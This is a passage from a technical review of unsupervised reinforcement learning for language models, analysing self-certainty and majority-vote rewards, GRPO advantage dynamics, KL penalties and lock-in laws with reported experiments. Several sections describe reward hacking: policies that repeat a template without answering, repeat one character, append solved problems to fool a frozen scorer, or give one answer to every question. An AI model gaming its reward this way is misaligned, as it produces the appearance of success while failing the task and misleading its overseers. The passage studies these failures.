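Joarder, Sikdar and colleagues (2026), in *Two is better than one*, trained on live self-certainty for much longer, as a baseline for a method that combines confidence with a vote-based reward. They again used training problems from the MATH dataset, with 882 responses per update for the Qwen2.5 models. The table shows accuracy on GSM8K, a test of grade-school word problems, for training on self-certainty and for otherwise similar training on reference answers.

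| Model | Updates | Peak with self-certainty | End with self-certainty | End with reference answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 340 | 72.9% (update 40) | 0.0% | 73.2% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 340 | 82.5% (update 40) | 0.0% | 85.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 240 | 88.5% (update 20) | 0.0% | 91.7% |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 200 | 76.0% (update 40) | 61.5% | 83.4% |

On the smallest model, the average entropy of the next-token distributions fell from 2.4 to 0.08 nats by update 60, roughly equivalent to going from 11 equally likely tokens to 1.08. Accuracy on MATH-500 peaked at 51.4% at the same checkpoint, so the model had become almost deterministic before its accuracy fell. GSM8K accuracy dropped to 44.9% at update 140, 22.4% at update 160 and zero from update 200. The average response shrank from about 990 tokens to about 100.

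By update 240, most of the model's responses followed one template. One problem was to find the age of Steve's son's wife, given that Steve is 60 and some facts about his family. The model wrote that it would take a systematic approach, gave the heading "Step 1: Determine Steve's age", said it would proceed step by step, and then repeated the heading. It never gave an answer. A repeated heading is easy to predict, so its self-certainty is high. Joarder and colleagues also note that many continuations are possible after words such as "however", "because" and "suppose". A confidence reward discourages these words, although arguments often depend on them.

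The 7-billion-parameter model failed more completely. From update 120 on, it never answered a test problem correctly, in 8 attempts at each GSM8K question and 16 at each MATH-500 question. A model that had only learned to prefer wrong answers would probably still have given some right ones by chance. Qwen3-1.7B-Base declined more slowly. After 200 updates, it still scored higher than it had before training on GSM8K (61.5% against 45.2%), but slightly lower on MATH-500 (51.0% against 52.8%).

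Most of the apparent conflict with Zhao and colleagues comes from the length of training. Their main runs on the two smaller models lasted 58 updates, about one pass through the 7,500 problems, while Joarder and colleagues trained for 340 updates, nearly six passes. Both used a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁶ and almost the same batch size. The longer runs peaked between updates 40 and 60, so Zhao and colleagues stopped near the peak. They also trained the 3-billion-parameter model for two passes and found that accuracy stayed near its peak. In Joarder and colleagues' experiment, the same model still scored 73.3% on GSM8K at update 160 and didn't fall below half its peak until update 280.

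The learning-rate schedule adds to the difference. Both groups used a cosine schedule, which normally lowers the rate to nearly zero by the end of the run. By update 55, a 58-update run is therefore taking tiny steps, which makes it easier to stay stable, while a 340-update run still has nearly its full learning rate.

A weak KL penalty is an unlikely explanation for the collapse. Joarder and colleagues set its coefficient to 0.005. Zhao and colleagues give the same default in their main text, although their hyperparameter list gives 0.0005 for the smaller models. When Zhao and colleagues removed the penalty, the 3-billion-parameter model still scored 59.8% on MATH-500, compared with 61.2% at a coefficient of 0.005. Its score on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, was 8.1% without the penalty and 15.3% with it. The model thus kept its mathematics scores for one pass even without the penalty,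 so a short stable run is weak evidence about longer ones.

The result for the 7-billion-parameter model needs more caution. Joarder and colleagues kept the learning rate at 3 × 10⁻⁶, which Zhao and colleagues had already found to cause a decline after a short improvement at this size. Zhao and colleagues' model trained without trouble at 1 × 10⁻⁶ for 117 updates, again about one pass. The higher rate wasn't harmful by itself, since the model trained on reference answers at that rate reached 91.7%. A lower rate might prevent the collapse or only delay it. Joarder and colleagues ran each configuration once, so the update at which a model failed may depend on chance. The basic pattern is more reliable, because all four models declined when trained on self-certainty, while their counterparts trained on reference answers held up.

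Scoring with the current policy was not enough to prevent exploitation in Zhao and colleagues' own tests, where other confidence rewards computed this way failed. With negative entropy as the reward, a 1.5-billion-parameter model learned to repeat a single character whatever the prompt. Rewarding the total log-probability of a response made responses shrink rapidly, since every extra token lowers the total. Rewarding the average log-probability made them too long.

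Zhao and colleagues' claim that live self-certainty "prevents" reward exploitation is therefore too strong. In their comparison, a live scorer avoided an exploit that worked against a frozen one under the same conditions. The longer runs show that the policy can later find a different exploit by changing how confident it is in its own text. A frozen scorer at least rules that out, because the policy cannot change how it scores a given text.

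### Fixed labels instead of a fixed scorer

Freezing the majority answers, unlike freezing a scorer, leaves the policy no neural scorer whose errors it could search for. Before training starts, the base model answers every training question several times, and the program stores each majority answer as a permanent pseudo-label. Training then no longer needs the base model. An appended problem adds no reward unless it causes an error in the program that extracts the final answer.

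Fixed labels also remove the incentive to give every question the same answer. A policy that always answers 0 would get the full reward from a live vote, but with stored labels it is rewarded only on questions where the base model's majority answer was 0. The labels can still be wrong, and a policy that learned them perfectly would repeat their mistakes, so its accuracy on the training questions would equal that of the base model's votes. But it could not raise its reward further by making its answers agree in some new way.

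However, stored labels go stale as the policy changes. Suppose the stored label is 42, the majority answer in the earlier 8-response example, and later in training the policy gives six answers of 36 and two of 42. If 36 is correct, an answer key and a live vote both give each response ending in 36 an advantage of +0.58 and each ending in 42 an advantage of −1.73. The stored label gives −0.58 and +1.73 instead, pushing the policy back towards its old mistake. If no response ends in 42, all the rewards are 0 and the question provides no training signal. A stale label can also help if 42 is correct and the policy has drifted to 36, because it still rewards the correct answer when a live vote would reward 36.

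*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* measures the overall effect in one training run of Qwen3-4B-Base. After 20 steps of training on live votes, the paper scores the policy's current responses twice, once with the current majority answers and once with the frozen base model's majority answers to the same questions. It then compares the two resulting updates with the update that reference answers would have produced. Each is split into a part along the reference update and a part at right angles to it, both measured as fractions of the reference update's length.

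| Source of the labels | Questions with a correct label | Part along the reference update | Part at right angles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current policy | 35% | 0.98 | 0.24 |
| Frozen base model | 33% | 0.63 | 0.29 |

The frozen labels were nearly as accurate as the current ones but produced much less of the useful update. The update was about 14 degrees away from the one computed with reference answers when the labels were current and, by the same arithmetic, about 25 degrees away when they were frozen. The paper attributes the loss to sharpening, in which the policy concentrates on fewer answers as training proceeds. Unlike current votes, stored votes don't reflect this change.

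So accuracy alone is a poor way to choose between the two kinds of label. Two sets of labels can be right equally often but on different questions, and their errors can favor answers that the current policy gives often or hardly ever. But much of the loss comes from a smaller step, which a higher learning rate could partly make up for. The measurement also covers only a single update in one run, so it doesn't show where a policy would end up after hundreds of updates on frozen labels, and collapse is mainly a problem of long runs.

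Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, give a related reason for recomputing labels. Older fine-tuning methods typically used one fixed set of majority answers for a single round, which limited how far a model could improve. They instead took a new majority vote at every update. On a large set of competition problems, this at first worked about as well as training on reference answers. Accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 updates and then fell. The collapsed model ended its responses with nearly the same final answer whatever the question, which stored labels would have rewarded only on problems where it matched the label.

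A compromise is to refresh the scorer or the labels at intervals. Zhao and colleagues suggest periodic updates, or a mixture of frozen and live scoring, for larger-scale training. Frequent updates bring back the feedback between the policy and its reward, but infrequent ones give the policy more time to exploit a fixed scorer or outgrow fixed labels. The best interval is probably different for scorers and labels, since a frozen scorer can fail outright within 100 policy updates, whereas stored labels become less useful more gradually.

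| Source of reward | What stays fixed | Failure |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen scorer | The base model's confidence in any text | The policy appends a solved problem; responses lengthen and accuracy collapses around update 100 |
| Frozen labels | One stored answer per question | The labels go stale; at step 20 they deliver 63% of the reference update, against 98% for current votes |
| Live scorer | Only the formula for confidence | In longer runs, a small model repeats a template of about 100 tokens and gives no answer |
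| Live vote | Only the rule for counting answers | Nearly the same answer to every question earns the full reward |

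## How the vote reward moves with the policy on a single question

When the current policy supplies the votes, the reward changes with the policy, and only the counting rule stays fixed. The simplest case is a single question with two possible answers, A and B, and three responses per vote. The probability $p$ that the policy answers A then determines how often each answer wins, what each response earns and how the update changes $p$. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (Ding, 2026) solves this case by ignoring the reasoning and treating the policy as a distribution over final answers.

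### The mean update

Training acts on the log-odds $z = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$, which are 0 at $p = 0.5$, 0.85 at 0.7 and 4.6 at 0.99. A small increase in $z$ raises the log-probability of A at the rate $1-p$ and changes that of B at the rate $-p$. REINFORCE, the simplest policy-gradient method, uses each response's reward directly as its advantage. It therefore moves $z$ by the step size $\eta$ times the average of reward times rate over the three responses. Only four outcomes are possible:

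| Votes for A | Probability | Rewarded responses | Change in $z$, divided by $\eta$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | $p^3$ | All three | $1-p$ |
| 2 | $3p^2(1-p)$ | The two ending in A | $\tfrac23(1-p)$ |
| 1 | $3p(1-p)^2$ | The two ending in B | $-\tfrac23\,p$ |
| 0 | $(1-p)^3$ | All three | $-p$ |

The mean update is the sum of each change times its probability. The two split votes contribute $+2p^2(1-p)^2$ and $-2p^2(1-p)^2$, which cancel. That leaves the unanimous groups:

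$$F = p^3(1-p) - p(1-p)^3 = p(1-p)(2p-1).$$

GRPO's mean update has the same shape, but it comes entirely from split votes because a unanimous group has zero advantages. Each split vote moves $z$ by $0.47\,\eta$ towards the answer with two votes, and A has the two votes more often than B when $p$ is above one half. The average update is $\sqrt2\,F$. Subtracting the mean reward without dividing by the standard deviation gives $\tfrac23 F$. In larger groups the three methods no longer give proportional updates, but Ding finds that all of them still push towards whichever answer has more than half the probability.

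Under REINFORCE, an answer key gives a mean update of $c(1-c)$ toward the correct answer, where $c$ is the policy's probability of giving that answer. The vote multiplies this update by $2c-1$. At $c = 0.7$ the policy moves toward the correct answer at 40% of the key's speed, and at $c = 0.3$ it moves away from it at 40% of that speed. Adding votes brings the factor closer to 1 when $c$ is above 0.5 and closer to −1 when $c$ is below 0.5, so a larger vote speeds up movement in whichever direction the policy already leans. At $c = 0.7$, the factor is 0.57 with five responses and almost exactly 1 with 65.

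### Three fixed points, two of them stable

The mean update is zero at $p = 0$, $p = \tfrac12$ and $p = 1$, but these points differ in what happens to a policy that starts near them.

At $p = 0.51$ the mean update is $+0.005$, and at 0.49 it is $-0.005$, so the midpoint is unstable and a policy near it moves further away. The slope of $F$ with respect to $z$ is 1/8 at the midpoint, so a small lead in log-odds grows by a fraction $\eta/8$ per update. At $p = 0.99$ the mean update is $+0.0097$, and at 0.01 it is $-0.0097$, so a policy near either end moves toward it. It can't reach 0 or 1 in a finite number of updates, because those values correspond to infinite log-odds.

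Training on an answer key also has fixed points at 0 and 1, because a policy that never produces the correct answer never earns a reward. But the fixed point at 0 is unstable. If the correct answer has a probability of 0.01, training on the key raises that probability whenever the answer is sampled, while training on the vote lowers it. Only the vote pulls the policy toward agreement on a wrong answer, and it does so just as strongly as toward agreement on the right one.

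These statements are about averages. Close to one half, the luck of a few groups can carry the policy to the other side.

Real questions usually have more than two candidate answers. Hwang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *The Race Is Decided Early!*, give the update for any number of them. If $N_a$ of the $G$ responses end in answer $a$, and the leading answer has a share $f$ of the votes, the logit of answer $a$ changes in proportion to

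$$\frac{N_a}{G}\,\big(\mathbf 1\{a \text{ leads}\} - f\big),$$

which GRPO divides by $\sqrt{f(1-f)}$. In the 8-response example with five votes for 42, two for 36 and one for 40, the three logits change by +0.48, −0.32 and −0.16. The runner-up loses more than the answer in last place, simply because it had more responses to penalise. Hwang and colleagues also prove, for a policy with a separate logit for each answer, that the most likely answer gains on every other answer in expectation.

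Their experiments suggest that the ends are stable in language models too. They trained three models on multiple-choice questions and counted a question as locked in once one answer reached a probability of 0.95. In the sets they kept training for 300 steps, 1,792 questions locked in, and no other answer later overtook the winner on any of them. The models answered with a single token, so the result doesn't cover long reasoning, where a change in the argument could also change the answer.

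### Training increases expected agreement

Let $J$ be the expected share of responses that receive the reward. In a group of three, all three agree with probability $1-3p(1-p)$, and otherwise two of them do, so

$$J = \big[1-3p(1-p)\big] + \tfrac23 \cdot 3p(1-p) = 1 - p(1-p).$$

Its slope in log-odds is

$$\frac{dJ}{dz} = \frac{dJ}{dp}\cdot\frac{dp}{dz} = (2p-1)\cdot p(1-p) = F.$$

This identity is calculated here and does not come from Ding. It means that plain REINFORCE on the vote follows the exact gradient of expected agreement. This is slightly surprising because the update rule treats the rewards as constants, which removed a whole term from the gradient in the case of self-certainty.

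With two answers and an odd group, nothing is lost, because one response can never change the total reward of the others. Suppose the group has $2m+1$ responses. If the other $2m$ are evenly split, $m$ of them earn the reward whichever way the last response goes. If they are not evenly split, one side leads by at least two, and a single vote cannot overturn it. The proof for a general odd group follows the same lines. Let $X$ be the number of A's among $2m$ responses. Adding one more A to them, instead of one more B, raises the number of rewarded responses by one if $X > m$, lowers it by one if $X < m$ and has no effect if $X = m$. Hence

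$$\frac{dJ}{dz} = p(1-p)\big(\Pr[X>m]-\Pr[X<m]\big),$$

and the right-hand side is Ding's formula for the mean update in a group of that size. The identity fails for even groups, where ties need a correction, and for three or more answers. For GRPO it holds only up to a positive factor that can vary with $p$, which is enough for agreement to rise on average.

The table shows the average path of a policy that starts with probability 0.7 on its leading answer. The policy is trained with plain REINFORCE, using groups of three sampled answers and a step size of 1.

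| Probability of the leading answer | Expected agreement $J$ | Accuracy if the leader is wrong | Accuracy if the leader is right | Updates so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0 |
| 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 15 |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 29 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 116 |
| 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.999 | 1,025 |

The agreement column rises from 0.79 towards 1 in the same way whether the right or the wrong answer leads. When the wrong answer leads, accuracy falls from 0.3 towards 0.

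In the last column, most of the movement happens early. Near the end, disagreement $\varepsilon = 1-p$ shrinks by only about $\eta\varepsilon^2$ per update, so each further tenfold reduction takes roughly ten times as long as the one before.

### He and colleagues' convergence theorem

He and colleagues describe the same process through the objective that many implementations use, which is expected reward minus a KL penalty:

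$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb E_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big).$$

A larger $\beta$ here means a stronger penalty, so the factor in the earlier formula for the best policy becomes $e^{r/\beta}$. The vote reward is 0 or 1, so responses with the majority answer gain a factor of $e^{1/\beta}$ on all the others. He and colleagues take the current policy as the reference at every step. If the majority answer has probability $p_k$ at step $k$, the best next policy gives it

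$$p^*_{k+1} = \frac{p_k\, e^{1/\beta}}{p_k\, e^{1/\beta} + 1 - p_k}.$$

This raises the log-odds by exactly $1/\beta$. At $\beta = 1$, a policy that starts at 0.60 and takes the full step each time goes to 0.80, 0.92 and 0.97. A single gradient update covers only part of the full step, so He and colleagues place the actual probability between $p_k$ and $p^*_{k+1}$.

Their Theorem 1 states that the probability of the initial majority answer converges geometrically to 1, assuming that the majority answer never changes during training and that every update makes effective progress. In the limit, responses with any other answer have probability zero, while those with the majority answer keep their original proportions to one another. If one line of argument for the majority answer was twice as common as another, it stays twice as common. The theorem therefore predicts a loss of variety in the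 answers but not in the lines of argument for the majority answer, at least for this idealised step.

The proof relies on a stronger assumption than its main statement does. He and colleagues first describe effective progress as $p_{k+1} > p_k$, but a sequence such as 0.60, 0.65, 0.675 and so on satisfies this without ever passing 0.70. In the proof, they assume that each update covers at least a fixed fraction $\eta_{\min}$ of the distance to $p^*_{k+1}$. Each update then eventually multiplies disagreement by at most about $1-\eta_{\min}(1-e^{-1/\beta})$. The theorem's rate of $e^{-1/\beta}$ applies only if every update reaches $p^*_{k+1}$.

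Ding's two-answer model does not satisfy this stronger assumption. As disagreement disappears, fewer groups carry any signal, and the fraction of the remaining distance covered at each step falls towards zero. The policy still converges to the same endpoint, but more slowly than at a geometric rate.

He et al. tested the theorem on four mathematics problems, training on each one separately with 1,024 responses per step. At the start, the most frequent answer had between 6.6% and 15.1% of the votes. Its share rose at each of the first ten steps and was between 98.5% and 99.8% at step 50, and the majority answer never changed. So a narrow plurality is enough for an answer to gain nearly all the probability. On the problem with the weakest initial plurality, disagreement was 20% at step 20, 3.9% at step 35 and 1.0% at step 50. Extrapolating from the first two figures gives 0.8% at step 50 under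 geometric decay and 2.2% under the slower law of the two-answer model. The observed 1.0% is closer to geometric decay, but one problem is weak evidence for either law.

The assumption of a stable majority is the weaker part. He and colleagues argue that a large enough vote finds the policy's most probable answer, and that training keeps this answer the most probable by raising its probability. The argument works for 1,024 responses, but many of their other runs use eight, which they consider reasonably stable. In a group of eight, an answer with 6.6% probability appears twice or more only about 9% of the time. On that problem, other answers or the tie-breaking rule would have decided most of the early votes, and the theorem would not have predicted which answer wins.

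Another check held the reward fixed. The model answered 1,024 problems eight times each and was then given 1,024 small updates using only the votes from those initial responses. The vote reward reached 1.0, as the formula predicts for a fixed reward, but accuracy on three sets of competition problems dropped to zero. The formula doesn't predict this drop, because it describes each question separately and implies that a majority answer that starts out correct will stay correct. Perhaps so many updates on old responses damaged the model in ways that a one-question calculation cannot represent.

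### What a fixed reference changes

The theorem depends on the reference moving with the policy. Each penalty then measures only the distance from the previous step, so no penalty holds the policy near its starting point. Many implementations use a fixed reference instead. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth*, for example, uses the initial policy as the reference in its objective.

With a fixed reference and a stable majority, the best policy is the same at every step, and its log-odds are those of the initial policy plus $1/\beta$. Training that maximises this objective stops there and does not continue to 1. For a majority answer that starts at 0.6:

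| $\beta$ | Final log-odds | Final probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 2.4 | 0.92 |
| 0.1 | 10.4 | 0.99997 |
| 0.005 | 200.4 | 1, to more than 80 decimal places |

A fixed reference removes the degenerate fixed point in principle, but the penalty has to be strong to matter in practice. At 0.005, the coefficient in the long self-certainty runs, the stopping point is so close to certainty that the difference would be undetectable in training.

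GRPO weakens the penalty's effect further. The calculation above uses a reward of 0 or 1 directly, whereas GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which becomes small when nearly all the sampled answers agree. For groups of 16 and $\beta = 1$, the stopping point, where GRPO's mean update balances the gradient of the penalty, is near 0.98 instead of 0.80, so a coefficient that looks strong can still allow almost complete agreement.

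A strong penalty also limits useful learning, as it does with a learned reward model. At $\beta = 1$, a correct answer that starts at probability 0.6 also stops at 0.80.

### How GRPO treats dissenters

Chen and colleagues write GRPO's advantages in closed form for a majority with vote share $v$:

$$A_{\text{supporter}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-v}{v}}, \qquad A_{\text{dissenter}} = -\sqrt{\frac{v}{1-v}}.$$

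For groups of 16 this gives:

| Votes for the majority | Each supporter | Each dissenter | Sum over supporters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | +0.88 | −1.13 | 7.9 |
| 12 | +0.58 | −1.73 | 6.9 |
| 15 | +0.26 | −3.87 | 3.9 |
| 16 | 0 | – | 0 |

In the earlier vote of 7 to 1, the dissenter's advantage was seven times the size of a supporter's, and at 15 to 1 it is 15 times. Chen and colleagues conclude that this imbalance suppresses exploration and drives the policy towards a single answer. They add that clipping doesn't help, because it leaves the sign of the advantage unchanged.

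The dissenter may be the only response that got the question right. An answer key would then give it +3.87 and each of the other 15 responses −0.26, which is the strongest encouragement GRPO can give to one response in a group of that size. The vote does the opposite, giving the dissenter −3.87 and each of the others +0.26. In the earlier example, a learned reward model also gave +3.87 to the one response it overrated. The vote avoids that error because it penalizes rare answers whether they are right or wrong, so it also eliminates rare good responses.

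The penalty on a dissenter can't exceed $\sqrt{G-1}$ in a group of $G$, although Chen and colleagues describe it as diverging. Dissenters also become rarer as the policy nears full agreement. On average, GRPO's push there is about $\sqrt{G-1}$ times that of plain REINFORCE, or nearly four times in groups of 16. The policy therefore reaches agreement faster under GRPO, but the fixed points are the same under REINFORCE, where a dissenter earns 0 and isn't penalized. Removing the division by the standard deviation would slow the loss of dissenting answers without preventing it.

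### Twenty-five problems trained one at a time

He et al. also tested whether training on a single problem corrects mistakes or only strengthens what the model already prefers. They took 25 random problems from MATH-500 and trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on each one separately for 100 epochs, with eight responses at a time. They tracked the model's preference by recording whether its response was correct under greedy decoding, in which the model always writes its most probable next token.

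On 22 of the 25 problems, training did not change whether the model was right, and the model only became more confident. Of the other three, two went from wrong to right and one went from right to wrong. In both improved cases, the highest-reward response was usually correct during training even though the greedy response was initially wrong. In the case that got worse, the highest-reward response alternated between correct and incorrect.

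The reward in these runs was the average log-probability of a response's tokens, which He and colleagues call trajectory-level entropy, rather than a vote. The runs are therefore good evidence for sharpening under a closely related reward, but only indirect evidence for the theorem about votes. The three changes are not evidence against that theorem either, because the greedy response follows the most probable token at each position, and its answer can differ from the one most sampled responses reach. Where the two differ, a vote reward could correct a wrong greedy answer while only strengthening the policy's most common answer. The measure also misses switches from one wrong answer to another, since they leave correctness unchanged.

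### Policies that are optimal for their own reward

A theory from outside language modelling describes fixed points of this kind. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, study predictions that change what they predict. In their example, a bank judges that an applicant is likely to default and charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. If $\mathcal D(\theta)$ is the distribution of data that results from using a model with parameters $\theta$, and $\ell$ is the loss, they define the risk of a model $\theta'$ on data that $\theta$ produced:

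$$\mathrm{DPR}(\theta,\theta') = \mathbb E_{Z\sim\mathcal D(\theta)}\,\ell(Z;\theta').$$

A model $\theta$ is *performatively stable* if no other $\theta'$ has a lower value of $\mathrm{DPR}(\theta,\theta')$, so retraining on the data it produces would return the same model. It is *performatively optimal* if it minimises $\mathrm{DPR}(\theta,\theta)$, which also accounts for how each model would change the data.

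Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference between the stable and optimal models with a biased coin whose bias shifts towards the prediction. With one choice of their constants, a model that ignored this feedback would predict heads with probability 0.70. The stable model predicts 0.75, and the coin then lands heads 75% of the time, giving an expected squared error of 0.1875. The optimal model predicts 0.83, which is too extreme because the coin lands heads only 77% of the time. Its expected squared error is still lower, at 0.183, because the coin has become more predictable, and this reduces the error by more than the inaccurate prediction adds.

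This applies to votes if the loss is replaced with the negative of the reward. One policy supplies the votes, and a best reply is a policy that would earn the most if its responses were compared with the winner. If the voting policy gives A a probability of 0.7, the best reply is always to answer A. The policies that are best replies to themselves are $p = 1$, $p = 0$ and, because both answers earn the same on average there, $p = \tfrac12$. These are also the fixed points of the mean update. The midpoint is performatively stable, meaning that no other policy would earn more in retraining against its votes, even though a policy disturbed slightly from the midpoint does not come back.

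Perdomo and colleagues distinguish two ways of retraining. In repeated risk minimisation, the developer finds the best model for the latest data in each round. With a vote, this would produce full agreement in a single round. In repeated gradient descent, the developer takes one gradient step and then collects new data. Reinforcement learning on a live vote resembles the second method.

The theory guarantees convergence to a single stable point only under strict conditions. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) lists three for repeated risk minimisation: the loss must be strongly convex (it curves upwards by at least a fixed amount everywhere), it must be smooth, and the data must not change too much when the model changes. The expected vote reward is linear in the replying policy's probabilities, so it fails the convexity condition, and the vote does have several stable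 points.

A strong KL penalty with a fixed reference supplies the missing curvature. In groups of three under plain REINFORCE, it turns the mean update into

$$p(1-p)\,\big[\,2p-1-\beta(z-z_0)\,\big],$$

where $z_0$ is the initial log-odds. The term $2p-1$ never rises faster than $\tfrac12$ per unit of $z$, so for $\beta \ge \tfrac12$ the bracket has exactly one zero, and every starting point leads to it. Below that value, a policy that starts near even odds can again have two stable outcomes, one on each side. The coefficient of 0.005 is a hundred times too small to rule this out.

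*Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) shows that stable solutions can be far from optimal and proposes minimising the performative risk directly. The vote has one such stable point, the midpoint, where expected agreement is at its minimum of 0.75. But direct optimisation would not help with wrong answers, because agreement is highest at both $p = 0$ and $p = 1$, which makes a unanimous wrong policy performatively optimal as well as stable. For example, a policy that answers 0 to everything is optimal in this sense on every problem, even when 0 is wrong.

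## Which answer the vote settles on

The mean update favors the leading answer, but each actual update is based on a single group of responses, and a group can easily have a majority for the other answer. If answer A has a probability of 0.55 and answer B has 0.45, B wins about 39% of eight-response votes. Hwang and colleagues treat training on one question as a race between the answers that are close at the start, and calculate how often the runner-up wins.

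### A few early votes

The gap between the two answers is $\zeta = \log(p_A/p_B)$, which is 0.20 in this example. With groups of eight, and with the group's mean subtracted from each reward but no division by the standard deviation, a vote of 5 to 3 moves the gap by $0.47\,\eta$ towards the winner, and a vote of 7 to 1 moves it by $0.22\,\eta$. A tie is broken at random and moves the gap by $0.5\,\eta$ in either direction. Near even odds, the average movement is $0.41\,\zeta\eta$ in the leader's favor, or $0.08\,\eta$ at a gap of 0.20. The random part of a single vote has a standard deviation of $0.45\,\eta$, more than five times that average.

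Over many votes, luck partly cancels, while the average push compounds. With a step size of 0.1, the gap grows by about 4% per update on average and doubles in 17 updates. Luck over those 17 votes has a standard deviation of 0.18, nearly as large as the initial gap, so B can take the lead by chance. The same compounding then widens B's lead.

Later votes matter less because they have a larger gap to overturn. In this example, half of the variance that decides the race comes from the first eight or nine updates and 90% from the first 28. Lock-in, at a probability of 0.95, comes much later. A gap of 0.20 would take about 65 updates to reach that threshold even if it kept growing at its initial rate, and growth slows as disagreement disappears.

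### The lock-in law

For a policy with a separate logit for each answer, Hwang and colleagues prove that as the step size shrinks, the outcome follows a simple law:

$$\Pr[\text{runner-up wins}] \approx \Phi^c\!\left(\frac{\zeta_0}{\bar\sigma\sqrt{\eta}}\right),$$

where $\zeta_0$ is the initial gap and $\Phi^c(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds $x$. All the luck of the race acts like one normal draw with standard deviation $\bar\sigma\sqrt\eta$, and the runner-up wins if the draw is larger than the initial gap.

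The noise constant $\bar\sigma$ adds up the randomness of the votes, giving less weight to later ones. With two answers it is

$$\bar\sigma^2 = \int_0^\infty v\,e^{-2rt}\,dt = \frac{v}{2r},$$

where $v$ is the variance of one vote's push, $r$ is the rate at which the gap grows, and time $t$ is the number of updates multiplied by $\eta$. For groups of eight, $v = 0.198$ and $r = 0.410$, so $\bar\sigma = 0.49$. The law then gives the runner-up these chances:

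| Initial probabilities | $\eta = 0.03$ | $\eta = 0.1$ | $\eta = 0.3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.51 and 0.49 | 32% | 40% | 44% |
| 0.55 and 0.45 | 0.9% | 10% | 23% |
| 0.60 and 0.40 | under 0.001% | 0.5% | 7% |

Smaller steps favor the leading answer because more votes are averaged before the gap has grown much. The law is exact only in the limit, but the error is small. Hwang and colleagues' exact calculation for two answers gives an error of about half a percentage point when $\eta = 0.3$.

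If several answers are tied or nearly tied, each gets its own normal draw, and the answer with the highest sum of starting logit and draw wins. Answers clearly below the leaders have almost no chance of winning. Hwang and colleagues simulated a question with two leading answers that each had a starting probability near 0.2 and six others near 0.1. None of the six won in 240,000 runs, although together they started with 60% of the probability. If one of them were correct, the untrained policy would produce it in about one sample in ten, but training on the vote would reduce its probability to almost zero.

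### Shared weights move the boundary

A language model computes all its logits from the same weights, so an update that lowers one answer's logit also moves the others. Hwang and colleagues describe this with a matrix $K$, called a kernel, whose entry $K_{ab}$ measures how far a push on the logit of $b$ moves the logit of $a$. If $\xi$ contains the pushes from one vote and $\lambda$ is the learning rate, the logits change by $\lambda K\xi$. The step size in the law becomes

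$$\eta = \tfrac12\,\lambda\,(K_{AA} + K_{BB} - 2K_{AB}).$$

Suppose A and B are tied for the lead, and a third answer, C, is losing votes. If C's logit depends on many of the same weights as A's, lowering C's logit also lowers A's. B then moves ahead even though A and B receive equal votes. B can also gain because its logit responds more strongly to each update than A's.

Hwang and colleagues call this effect spillover. It keeps pushing in one direction, while luck partly cancels, so at small step sizes spillover usually decides a close race. The starting point from which both leaders have equal chances is no longer a tie, and the law becomes

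$$\Pr[\text{runner-up wins}] \approx \Phi^c\!\left(\frac{\zeta_0 + B_K}{\bar\sigma_K\sqrt{\eta}}\right),$$

where $B_K$ is the accumulated spillover, negative if it favors the runner-up, and $\bar\sigma_K$ is the noise constant adjusted for the kernel.

The shift can reverse the likely result. In one constructed kernel, a third answer starts at 0.20 and $B_K$ is −0.083. If the two leading answers start at 0.41 and 0.39 and the step size is 0.01, the runner-up wins 76% of the time, compared with 14% under the law without spillover. So the initial vote shares alone may not show which answer is most likely to win.

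### Predictions made before training

To test the theory, Hwang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen2.5-7B with LoRA, which trains small matrices added to the network's existing weights. For each model, they chose 500 ten-option questions from the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU-Pro. In the main experiments, each run trained on one question until it locked in.

Before training, they measured each question's kernel and simulated the race 2,000 times with the kernel fixed at its initial value. Their forecast for each question was the share of simulations that the leader lost. They saved cryptographic fingerprints of the forecasts and test code, which would reveal any later change. For comparison, they fitted a logistic regression to the actual outcomes, using the initial gap, the largest probability and the entropy. They trained it on half of the questions and tested it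 on the other half, then swapped the halves.

The table gives Brier scores, the average squared difference between a forecast probability and the outcome. Lower is better, and always forecasting 50% scores 0.25. The tests left out races that were more than 99% certain according to the simulation.

| Model | Runs | Forecast before training | Logistic model fitted to outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 2,002 | 0.149 | 0.224 |
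| Llama-3.2-1B | 917 | 0.143 | 0.227 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 418 | 0.117 | 0.183 |

The logistic model did not use the kernel, so its poor predictions mainly show that the initial probabilities leave out much of what decides a close race. In races where the formula with $B_K$ predicts that the two leaders will stay ahead, it did almost as well as the simulation, with Brier scores about 0.002 higher. In the other races, a third answer often won.

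Some of the tests set in advance failed. The law without spillover fitted the outcomes only if the step size was multiplied by 12 to 40. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, Hwang and colleagues added the simulation tests after seeing this failure in a first set of runs, but before training the runs in the table. The simulation's probabilities were also somewhat too extreme for the two smaller models and too cautious for the largest, so they are more useful for ranking questions by risk than as exact odds.

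Luck sometimes corrects a model's initial preference for a wrong answer. On questions where Qwen2.5-1.5B initially favored a wrong answer and the runner-up was correct, the runner-up won 19% of runs with four responses per vote, 15% with eight or sixteen, and 12% with 32. With more responses per vote, the result follows the model's initial preference more closely, even when that preference is wrong.

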